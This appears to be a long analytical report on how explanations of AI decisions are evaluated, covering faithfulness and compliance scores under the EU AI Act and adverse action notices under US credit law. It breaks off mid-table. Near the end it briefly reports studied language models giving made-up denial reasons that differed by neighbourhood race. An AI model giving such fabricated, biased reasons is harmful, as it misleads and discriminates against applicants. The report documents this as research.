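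Explanations do help in some tasks. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews, which they do poorly without help. Highlighting words with LIME improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words improved it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so much of the benefit may be unrelated to faithfulness. The highlights may have made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often.

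### Feeling informed without judging better

People given a poor explanation may be unable to tell that it isn't helping them. In the three-stage experiment, participants became more confident as they saw more of the AI's output, although the explanation didn't make them more accurate. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the AI only when the heatmap was fully correct. This matters because satisfaction is simple to measure, and a provider could easily present it as evidence that its explanations work.

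*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations designed to help people act with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Participants were about equally satisfied with the AI agent in both cases, and this satisfaction was almost unrelated to how many errors they made (r = −0.07). Errors were more strongly correlated with satisfaction with the practice phase (r = −0.39) and with the perceived explanatory power of the explanations (r = −0.32). Some ratings can therefore help predict errors, but even the best of these accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

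Accurate information can also mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's 93.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each. One group saw only basic information about the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates.

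The group with the most information agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and more often followed it when it was wrong. Their average satisfaction score was 34.2, compared with 26.4 for the others, and they trusted the model more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the other two. Nobody in any group correctly described how the model worked.

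All the information was accurate, but the researchers deliberately left out the importance of each feature, which would have exposed the model. The experiment is therefore not evidence against faithful feature attributions, but it does show that adding information irrelevant to the model's fairness can make people more satisfied with an explanation and more trusting of the model.

### Can people detect discrimination from an explanation?

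A loan officer who sees gender near the top of a list of reasons should be able to tell that something is wrong. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognise unfairness when a model used a protected feature directly. They had no significant effect when the bias came from a proxy, a feature that looks neutral but is linked to the protected one, as a postcode can be to ethnicity. Removing gender from a credit model is easy, so bias in a lender's model is more likely to involve proxies.

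Recognising unfairness didn't lead to fairer decisions either. Participants' own decisions favoured one gender more strongly with explanations than without them. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, may partly explain why. In their study, explanations changed how fair the AI seemed, and this perception was related to how readily people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

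Perceived fairness can also depend on presentation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which students considered simple decision-tree explanations fairer than explanations of complex models, although the underlying decisions were equally biased. *Discrimination Exposed?* (2025), by Skirzynski and colleagues, examines how reliable explanations are for judging fairness. Günther and colleagues list it among the works that argue against using explanation methods in high-stakes settings.

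People seem to do better with information about groups. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard about an algorithm that suggests vacancies. It showed, among other things, how often each group received suggestions compared with the average. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent more time on the tasks were more likely to succeed.

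Participants' understanding of the dashboard and its metrics remained limited, with a median test score of 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. How well they thought they understood the metrics depended more on prior familiarity than on their actual understanding. The dashboard's home page displayed the three groups with the highest measured bias, so participants may not have needed much understanding to find a disadvantaged group. The researchers recommend checking people's understanding before they make higher-stakes decisions.

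The advantage of group information makes sense because discrimination is usually a difference in how people are treated. An applicant who learns that her low balance led to her refusal can't see whether the model would have accepted a man with the same balance. Someone with access to the model can check this by changing one fact about the applicant and running the model again, as researchers did with résumés, or by comparing refusal rates between groups.

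### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness or satisfaction as goals in themselves and ask how much an explanation improves a particular decision. The evaluator must then specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine which action is best, and the value of each outcome. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one is worth 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while not ordering one is worth 0.5 in either case. The biopsy is therefore the better choice if the probability of disease is above 50%.

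They define three quantities:

- The theoretical value is the most that a perfect decision-maker could gain from the available information about each case.
- The complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is the actual difference in people's results with and without the explanation.

In the biopsy example, the theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could achieve by treating all patients alike. If this figure is close to zero, no explanation, however faithful, can be expected to help much. A provider can also use the complementary value to avoid running a pointless study. In the product review task, most of the explanations contained almost no information that wasn't already reflected in people's own judgments, so the evaluator could have predicted the disappointing results.

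Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a case's features and the model's prediction can't improve the decisions of a perfectly rational person who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. If such an explanation helps a loan officer, it must do so by helping her use information she already has, which is a good reason to test explanations on people.

This approach can favor explanations that help people decide but don't accurately describe the model. The random highlights improved people's accuracy, but a bank could not reasonably use them to explain to an applicant why it refused her. If someone relies on an explanation as a statement about the model, it should be true, even if a false one would lead to equally good decisions.

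### Reasons for contesting a decision

An applicant who is refused a loan may want reasons so that she can challenge the decision. Explanations could help her do that even if they don't improve the loan officer's accuracy. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, studies how explanations can help people without technical knowledge understand and contest systems used by public institutions.

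This objection is partly compatible with the decision-based view, because contesting is also a decision. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) includes whether to sue a firm among the decisions that explanations can inform. If a complaint costs the applicant $50 in time and fees, and winning is worth $500 to her, complaining makes sense when her chance of success is above 10%. Suppose only 5% of refusals rest on a mistake in the bank's records. If she knows nothing else, she should accept the refusal. But if the bank tells her it refused her because of a missed payment, and she knows she has never missed one, her chance of success is much higher.

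The proof about perfectly rational people doesn't apply to the applicant, because it assumes the person already has the data the model used. She hasn't seen the bank's record, so the explanation gives her new information, which she can compare with what she knows about her own life.

Faithfulness matters more directly for the applicant than for the loan officer. If the explanation blames a missed payment but the model refused her because of her debt, she could get the payment record corrected and be refused again. A suitable experiment would give people explanations of sound and faulty refusals and count how often they contest each kind, much like the count of right and wrong reliance. The experiments above measured people's predictions, decisions and opinions, so they provide little evidence on whether explanations help people contest faulty refusals.

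Some people would go further and say that the bank owes the applicant its reasons even if she can't change the result. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right of this kind in *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT Research's summary (2025), they accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The evidence on decision-making partly supports them, because many explanations don't help the people who receive them. But it doesn't show what the bank owes the applicant, and her right to an explanation under Article 86 doesn't depend on whether she would use it to make a better decision.

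## Can compliance with the law be expressed as a score?

The AI Act sets no minimum score for explanations, but researchers have tried to work out what a metric suited to the law would look like. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, derived four criteria from the Commission's draft of the Act:

- **Risk-focused:** the metric measures how well explanations let people assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of those affected.
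- **Model-agnostic:** it works for every kind of AI the Act regulates, from neural networks to hand-written rules.
- **Goal-aware:** it adapts to the needs of different recipients in all the uses listed in Annex III.
- **Intelligible and accessible:** people can find out how the metric works and reproduce its results.

The loan provider's faithfulness score of 0.9 does badly on this list because it doesn't measure whether anyone can recognise a risk from the explanation, and it stays the same whether the reader is an engineer or an applicant.

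*Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the paper, found no metric that seemed to meet all the criteria. Studies with people can cover any model and many goals, but they are expensive and may give different results when repeated. Computed metrics are cheap and repeatable, but most suit only one form of explanation or one kind of question. *Artificial Intelligence Explainability Requirements of the AI Act* (Walke, Bennek and Winkler, 2023) adds that the Act's rules on explainability are so abstract that it is hard to derive specific metrics from them.

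The criteria also don't require an explanation to be true. In the 2021 paper, truthfulness is separate from explainability, since a false scientific theory can still be a good explanation. That may be reasonable in philosophy, but the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. A metric could meet all four criteria and still give a high score to a letter that gives the wrong reasons.

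### Counting answers to questions

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) starts from a philosophical theory in which explaining means answering questions so that someone understands. Its metric, the Degree of Explainability (DoX), estimates how much information a text gives in answer to basic questions such as "why", "how" and "what".

The evaluator lists the aspects that need explaining, for example the result of a loan application and the factors that could change it. Software splits the text into small statements, removes near-duplicates, and uses a language model to estimate how pertinent each statement is to each question about each aspect:

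average DoX = Σ pertinence of all statements / (number of question types × number of aspects)

A sentence explaining that angina occurs when the heart gets too little oxygen scores 0.29 against a list of aspects of heart disease, while a sentence about getting an article published scores 0.

Sovrano and Vitali used data from an experiment in which 103 people answered a quiz about a credit approval system. One group saw a page with a DoX of 1.19, which gave the decision and the main factors behind it. The other could also explore 58 web pages of background, which raised the DoX to 18.75. The second group did better on questions that the original page didn't answer, such as which credit inquiries can affect a score. This is unsurprising, since 50 of the added pages came from a consumer website about credit scores. The DoX rose almost sixteenfold mainly because of general information, which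 would not explain to an applicant why the model refused her.

Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that DoX does not measure whether the text is true and has no upper limit. With a different language model, the two scores were 0.72 and 12.86. Sovrano and Vitali do not say what score the law might require.

Questions are more useful than a score for choosing an explanation method. *Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Vilone, 2024) matches the questions each method answers with the goals of the legal duties. Under this approach, an applicant who asks what would change the result needs a counterfactual, because even a very accurate feature attribution would not answer that question.

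### A compliance score for ten methods

The framework that Sovrano and colleagues published in 2026 turns their ratings of explanation methods into a compliance score between 0 and 1 for each legal provision. They rated ten methods on seven properties of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited"). A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision calls for. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75, and a partly required one 0.5.

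A filter then gives a score of 0 to methods that explain the wrong thing or apply at the wrong time. Partial dependence plots (PDP) score 0 for Article 86 because they show how a model's average output varies with a feature, while the article concerns individual decisions already made. LIME scores 0 for the technical documentation under Article 11 because it explains single outputs, while the documentation has to describe the system before anyone uses it.

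For the remaining methods, the calculation has two steps:

group score = Σ(weight × rating / 5) / Σ weights

compliance score = average of the group scores

These are the ratings for Article 86 of SHAP and of Anchors, a method that searches for short if-then rules that almost always lead to the same output:

| Property | Group | Weight | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no irrelevant features | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 4 |
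| Omits no relevant features | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Stability | Robustness | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | Robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Sparsity (few features) | Complexity | 1 | 3 | 5 |

SHAP gets 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, so its compliance score is the average, 0.80. Anchors is second with 0.68, the average of 0.70, 0.33 and 1.0. RuleSHAP, DiCE and CEM tie for third at 0.67, although the published ranking lists only RuleSHAP. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to select rules, DiCE generates counterfactuals, and CEM looks for minimal sets of features that support or would change an output. LIME is last with 0.40.

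### What the average hides

Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the framework treats as mandatory under Article 86. In the loan model with three features, "high debt leads to refusal" and "a missed payment leads to refusal" are both correct rules for an applicant with high debt and a missed payment. Anchors searches partly at random, so the reason given in the applicant's letter could change from one run to the next. When the ratings are averaged, the top rating for sparsity makes up for the low rating for stability.

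Sparsity determines a third of the score because it is the only complexity property that counts for Article 86. Faithfulness has two mandatory properties, which share another third. Raising the sparsity rating by one point adds 0.067 to the score, while raising the rating for naming no irrelevant features by one point adds only 0.033. Nothing in Article 86 suggests that brevity should count twice as much as avoiding false reasons. If all five properties go into a single weighted average instead, SHAP stays first with 0.84, but Anchors drops to fifth with 0.64.

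Dividing the ratings by 5 also gives a method 0.2 for a property it doesn't exhibit at all. Under the framework's own rules, a method gets 0 if its documentation doesn't mention a required property, so a known failure scores higher than missing information. An evaluator could fix this by using (rating − 1) / 4, which gives an absent property 0 instead of a 0.2 that could be mistaken for partial compliance. SHAP would then score 0.75, Anchors 0.60 and LIME 0.25. The order would stay the same because the change affects every score in the same way.

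Sovrano and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are by raising and lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2. The rankings for faithfulness, robustness and complexity did not change. This is some reassurance about the weights, but the test did not vary the ratings. If Anchors had a 4 for sparsity instead of a 5, its score under Article 86 would fall to 0.61, and it would again be fifth. SHAP's first place is more secure, since it would keep the lead after any one-point change to a single rating.

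### Where the ratings come from

ChatGPT (GPT-4o) proposed the first ratings. Sovrano and colleagues then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one. The final ratings are therefore their own judgment, although the chatbot's numbers may have influenced them. They settled disagreements by rereading the research together, so the published table doesn't show which ratings they had disagreed on.

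The stability ratings seem to mix two properties. The framework defines stability as giving similar explanations for similar inputs, but it rates Anchors and DiCE low because their results vary between runs, and gives SHAP a 4 because its values are usually stable "for a fixed model and input". A method can give an applicant the same reasons on every run and still give very different reasons to someone almost like her. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, Kernel SHAP's explanations changed more than LIME's when the input changed slightly, yet the framework gives SHAP a 4 and LIME a 1.

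The ratings describe methods in general, not deployed systems. Every bank that uses SHAP gets 0.80 for Article 86, regardless of its model, replacement values or letters to applicants. A bank that never sends applicants an explanation could get the same score. The top ratings for faithfulness also assume exact SHAP values, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. Even exact values may not tell an applicant whether a larger balance would help her.

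Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as indicators for choosing promising methods, not as proof of compliance, and say that the ratings are meaningful only in relation to the other methods they assessed. They plan to have legal and technical experts test the framework on real deployments. However, they also write that a score can be read as a "percentage of regulatory alignment". That phrase could lead readers to treat the score as a measure of compliance, but a bank that gives an applicant 80% of the explanation she is entitled to has not met its duty.

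### Minimum thresholds instead of an average

A legal duty usually contains several requirements, and meeting one well doesn't excuse failing another. A minimum threshold for each property reflects this better than an average. The framework's filter already works this way, since a method of the wrong scope gets 0 however good its ratings are. Sovrano and colleagues mention fixing minimum thresholds for each property before engineers choose a method, but their formula doesn't include any.

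Suppose a method needs a rating of at least 3 on every property that counts for a provision:

| Provision | Highest compliance scores | Methods that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP, CEM and DiCE 0.67 | SHAP, RuleSHAP |
| Articles 13–14 | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, PDP 0.65 | SHAP, RuleSHAP, PDP, RuleFit |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, PDP 0.70 | SHAP, RuleSHAP, PDP, RuleFit |

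RuleFit, which combines rules from many decision trees, passes for two of the three, but Anchors, CEM and DiCE fail the stability requirement for Article 86. SHAP and RuleSHAP do well under both approaches, so a developer has some reason to shortlist them.

Thresholds also avoid an assumption needed for averaging, that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. This is doubtful for expert judgments, and a threshold only requires the ratings to be in the right order.

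But someone has to choose the threshold, and with a minimum of 4, no method passes for any of these provisions. The number 3 has no legal meaning either, particularly on a scale that only compares methods with each other. A useful threshold would apply to something measured on the bank's own system, such as how often a second run gives the same applicant the same reasons. An average could still help the bank choose between systems that meet all the minimums.

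A checklist is the simplest version of this approach. In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) turned the documentation duties in Annex IV into 65 questions, all of which need a positive answer. They based the questions on an earlier text of the Act and note that the final version requires six more. When they applied the checklist to IBM's public documentation for a demonstration credit approval system, about 54% of the required information was missing, including any explicit mention of a risk management system. A provider with positive answers to 64 of the 65 questions could advertise a score of 98%, but it would still have to supply the missing answer.

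Yes/no questions still require judgment, because someone has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough. The researchers tried to automate this step and compared the results with the opinions of three legal experts. ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4 had important problems. Scores from a tool that retrieves relevant passages and rates them with DoX correlated moderately with the experts' judgments, so the tool could help find gaps in a draft before a lawyer reads it.

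Lawyers don't always agree about compliance. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three of six raters with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant) with one article of the EU AI Act. The articles included human oversight but not Article 13 or Article 86. Agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one much stricter than the others and one more lenient. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786.

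The raters disagreed most sharply about the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3.7, a moderately favourable score that reflects none of their opinions. To decide whether the system complied, an authority would have to read the raters' reasons and find out why one of them thought it very probably did not.

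## What has consumer credit shown, where reasons must already be given?

US lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before faithfulness scores existed. They have an established form for these reasons and, in many cases, a procedure for deriving them from a model. But a lender has to make several choices when turning the model's output into a letter, and each can change the reasons the applicant reads.

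### The duty to state principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, covers refusals of credit and some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice that states its principal reasons or tells her she can ask for them.

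The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the notice has to include it.
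- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.
- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If the lender uses both a scoring system and a person's judgment, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed.

Shanklin and colleagues say the duty to give reasons has two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve their applications or correct errors. Both purposes depend on accurate reasons, since a lender could otherwise hide discrimination behind a harmless reason.

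### Which guidance on complex models is still in force?

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) added in another circular that lenders cannot simply use its sample forms and checklists if these don't reflect the actual reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

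The circulars explained a duty that exists without them, so withdrawing them did not remove it. The Act and the official interpretation still apply, as does an appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026. Under this appendix, a lender cannot just tick the closest reason on a sample form. If it considers only references from banks, it has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". In 2026 the CFPB removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its effects, but it kept the notice requirements.

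For decades, lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit. Federal Reserve examiners still reported frequent violations in July 2025, including reasons that were not specific enough, according to *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

### From a model to a notice

On a traditional scorecard, applicants earn points for each factor, and the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different main reasons, and the lender could lawfully put either first. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for the length of her credit history. Applicants who barely passed average 25 and 12, so her largest shortfall by the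 first method is income. By the second method it is credit history, because all applicants average 22 and 25.

A neural network gives no separate points for income, so the lender needs attributions. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for this at the US bank Wells Fargo. With the printing of the notice added, it has five steps:

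1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Divide the difference between the applicant's output and the reference's output among the features.
3. Group features that measure nearly the same thing.
4. Rank the groups by their contributions.
5. Print the top few as reasons.

The second step uses baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, which computes Shapley values by replacing feature values with those of the reference profile. The SHAP values for the three-feature loan model were computed this way, with 0 as the replacement value. B-Shap also extends the CFPB's first method. If the model is additive and the lender averages the contributions over applicants who just passed, each contribution equals the shortfall in points that the CFPB describes.

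Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated credit card data, with a neural network that predicts the probability of default from ten features. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above 25%. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which such models usually add up evidence. One applicant has a predicted default probability of 85.8%, and her log-odds are 5.91 higher than the reference's.

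| Without grouping | Contribution | With grouping | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts past due, last 12 months | 1.85 | Accounts and amounts past due | 4.48 |
| Amount past due | 1.71 | Age of credit history | 1.79 |
| Age of credit history | 1.57 | Utilization | −0.02 |
| Accounts past due, last 6 months | 0.98 | Balances | −0.33 |

If the notice can list only two reasons, both will be about late payments unless the lender groups the features. If the lender groups them, the second reason will be the age of her credit history.

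The contributions also depend on how features are grouped. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes the online lender's own practice of adding up the SHAP values of similar features. Nair and colleagues instead move all the features in a group together when they compute the contributions. For the three late-payment features, adding up the values gives 4.55, while moving them together gives 4.48. The contribution of credit age differs by 0.22 between the two methods. The ranking is the same here, but it might change if two groups had closer contributions.

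Giving a fixed number of reasons can also mislead. For another of their applicants, credit age and credit inquiries account for about 96% of the difference from the reference. A lender that always gives four reasons would also list balances (3.9%) and utilization (0.5%), which are hardly principal reasons.

### The choice of reference

This second applicant has a default probability of 29.4%, so she narrowly missed approval. The reference is a favourable profile with a probability of 1.6%. The procedure explains the gap of 3.24 in log-odds between them, but she needed to close only 0.22 of it to be approved. The contributions therefore mostly describe how an applicant near the threshold differs from a very safe one. If the reasons for that gap differ from the reasons she missed the threshold, she is given the wrong reasons for her denial.

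Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found that the main reason for refusing an applicant can depend on which people near the threshold the lender compares her with. They simulated credit records, trained a model and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to her in the model's decision trees. Switching between these two groups changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model had much less effect in this simulation. When they kept the random group and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the main reason changed for only about 7%.

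One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her credit limit. Sudjianto and Burakov selected her as an extreme case:

| Factor | Contribution, random references | Contribution, similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit, such as credit cards | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Three other factors together | −0.44 | 0.01 |
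| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The similar references had all missed payments too, so her delinquency distinguished her less from them. But they used only 27% of their limits on average, so her card use stood out. The contributions in each column add up to the gap they explain, apart from rounding, so checking the sums would not show which comparison to use.

With random references, the second reason would be the age of her credit history, although her oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulated risk formula is designed to treat newer histories as less risky when card use is high. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it could list only "length of credit history". She would probably conclude that her history was too short, when its length had actually counted against her. Upstart says it has developed a method to provide "directional information" about the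 effect of features, which could prevent this misunderstanding.

### The FinRegLab study

Lenders often buy explanation software rather than write their own. The nonprofit FinRegLab and the Stanford professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested such tools on credit models. They published their first results in 2022 and an update in July 2023. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) lists tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, alongside several open-source ones.

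The researchers built four models for approving credit cards. The simplest was a logistic regression with more than 40 features, and the most complex included a neural network with several hundred. They applied the tools to tasks from three areas of US regulation: adverse action notices, fair lending and model risk management.

Because nobody knew the correct explanations for these models, the researchers tested fidelity by checking whether a tool reliably identified features that mattered for the regulatory task. They tested consistency by comparing different tools' results for the same model.

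FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that some tools reliably identified important features, even for complex models, but that no tool was best at every task. It concluded that lenders have to choose a tool for their particular model and task, and interpret its output with an understanding of the data. Providers therefore can't assume that a tool that worked well on another lender's model will work well on theirs, or that a tool suited to notices will also find the causes of unequal approval rates.

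Explanations were less useful for improving fairness. The researchers tried the traditional approach of finding the features that contribute most to a disparity and removing or adjusting them, but this made the models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Software that automatically generated many alternative models found some with smaller disparities and smaller losses of accuracy. A correct list of influential features was therefore not the most useful starting point for reducing discrimination.

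The study is more than three years old and covers only credit cards. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded the wider project, and people from lenders and a credit bureau commented on the overview. The financial industry has an interest in regulators accepting complex models with explanation tools, though these ties don't invalidate the results.

### What does the Wells Fargo procedure count as a good notice?

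Shanklin and colleagues chose Nair and colleagues' procedure as their case study because it came from industry, and Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for it. They asked what faithfulness metric someone judging notices by this procedure would be using, perhaps without noticing.

Printing the k factors with the largest B-Shap contributions is the same as choosing the notice whose factors have the highest average contribution. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this ranking is identical to the one produced by a variant of faithfulness correlation:

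notice score = corr over D (drop in log-odds when D is replaced, share of the named factors that are in D)

Here, D is a group of factors that the evaluator sets to the reference's values. A notice scores well if the log-odds tend to fall further when D contains more of the factors it names. With m factors in total, the weight of each group is proportional to

1 / [C(m, |D|) × |D| × (m − |D|)]

where |D| is the number of factors in the group and C(m, |D|) is the number of groups of that size.

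The proof rewrites a factor's B-Shap contribution as a weighted sum of these drops. This sum equals a positive constant times the average of "drop if the factor is in D, otherwise 0", plus another constant, and both constants are the same for every factor. Averaging this contribution over the named factors replaces "is in D" with the share of named factors in D. That share has the same mean and variance for every notice of the same length, so converting the average into a correlation only shifts and rescales the scores.

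A provider could present this correlation as a test of its notices, but a top score would show only that the provider followed the procedure. The same is true when SHAP values are tested on Shapley-weighted perturbations.

### Which choices does the law justify?

Shanklin and colleagues examined in detail the choice of reference and how to treat factors that act together. They left the use of correlation for future work.

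The lender should arguably compare a refused applicant with a reference tied to the standard for approval, preferably one close to the threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and the CFPB's first method uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. If she wants to qualify next time, she also needs to know how she fell short of that standard. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a much safer profile.

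This argument is persuasive, but it only narrows the choice of reference group. Both reference groups in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation had just passed, yet they gave different main reasons for about a third of refused applicants. The CFPB's wording seems closer to the random group, since it refers to the average of those who just passed, not to the ones most like the applicant. The CFPB's second method, which uses all applicants, also remains lawful, so a lender has good reasons to prefer a reference group near the threshold but isn't required to use one.

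The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but add nothing separately. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, giving history and utilization 2 each. These are the scores for the possible two-reason notices, leaving out those that only swap history for utilization:

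| Reasons in the notice | Average contribution | Correlation score | Fall in log-odds if she corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Utilization, delinquency | 2.50 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Utilization, inquiries | 2.25 | 0.51 | 6.5 |
| Utilization, short history | 2.00 | 0.43 | 4 |

The procedure selects delinquency and inquiries. But correcting her utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of those. If a credit bureau had recorded her utilization wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

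Splitting the effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice. It is the right approach if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the gap, but the regulation doesn't define the term this way, and the lender doesn't have to report shares. The aim of helping applicants find errors is also a reason not to split the effect.

Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't solve the problem. In the three-feature loan model, it would put the short history ahead of the debt and the missed payment, as feature ablation did. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects.

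A lender could instead choose the pair with the largest combined effect, as in the last column of the table. The notice would then name utilization and delinquency here, and debt and the missed payment in the loan model. But it would leave out the short history, which contributes to the joint effect as much as utilization does, and a lender may not omit a principal reason. This method would also fail if any one of three problems were enough for refusal, because an applicant who corrected two would still be refused. No ranking rule seems to suit every model, so the lender should at least check for strong joint effects and test how its notices handle them.

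### What carries over to other high-risk uses?

Credit decisions are unusually easy to explain. The data are tabular, and applicants can understand most of the feature names. The lender usually has a threshold, which makes "approved applicants" a natural comparison, and it knows who will receive the notice. A chest X-ray has none of these advantages. Its pixels have no individual meaning, and the comparison depends on whether the doctor wants to know why the system flagged pneumonia rather than a healthy lung or another disease. The doctor and the patient may also need different explanations.

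Hiring is closer to credit, but an employer with one vacancy may reject a candidate who meets every requirement because someone else is better. Comparing the rejected candidate with a minimum standard would not explain the rejection, and comparing them with the person hired could reveal private information about that person.

In all these fields, a provider that reports feature attributions should record what it compared the case with, how it grouped the features and how often another reasonable choice of either would change the leading reasons. The US rule on mixed decisions is also useful outside consumer credit. If a hiring tool recommends a candidate and a manager then rejects her, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the tool's output doesn't explain the rejection.

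The form of the US notice is a poorer model for Europe. A creditor can satisfy Regulation B by naming a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining it, but that would probably not satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which requires an intelligible account of how the company used a person's data.

Using standard reasons also doesn't stop a system from making them up. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), language models assigned denial codes to mortgage applications that differed in whether the property was in a minority or a White neighbourhood.

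One of the models in *Hidden in the Reasons*, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, cited credit history in 52.6% of cases for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for the White versions of the same applications. The prompt contained no credit information, so anyone who compares such a reason with the input can reject it without a faithfulness metric.

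## What should a provider's evidence contain, and who can check it?

A score becomes usable as evidence when the provider records which claim it supports, who will rely on that claim and how the provider tested it. The AI Act requires technical documentation but does not prescribe a format for evidence about explanations, so the file below is a proposal.

### An evidence file for the loan system

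In this example, the provider tests the loan model, which uses three yes/no facts and refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. The test covers 1,000 randomly chosen refused applicants, of whom 176 have both high debt and a missed payment. The bank gets SHAP values for each refusal, and the applicant gets a letter that names every fact that would have to change. The results in the first two columns follow from the model's formula, but the trial with loan officers is invented.

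| | Predicting the score | Advising the applicant | Helping the loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
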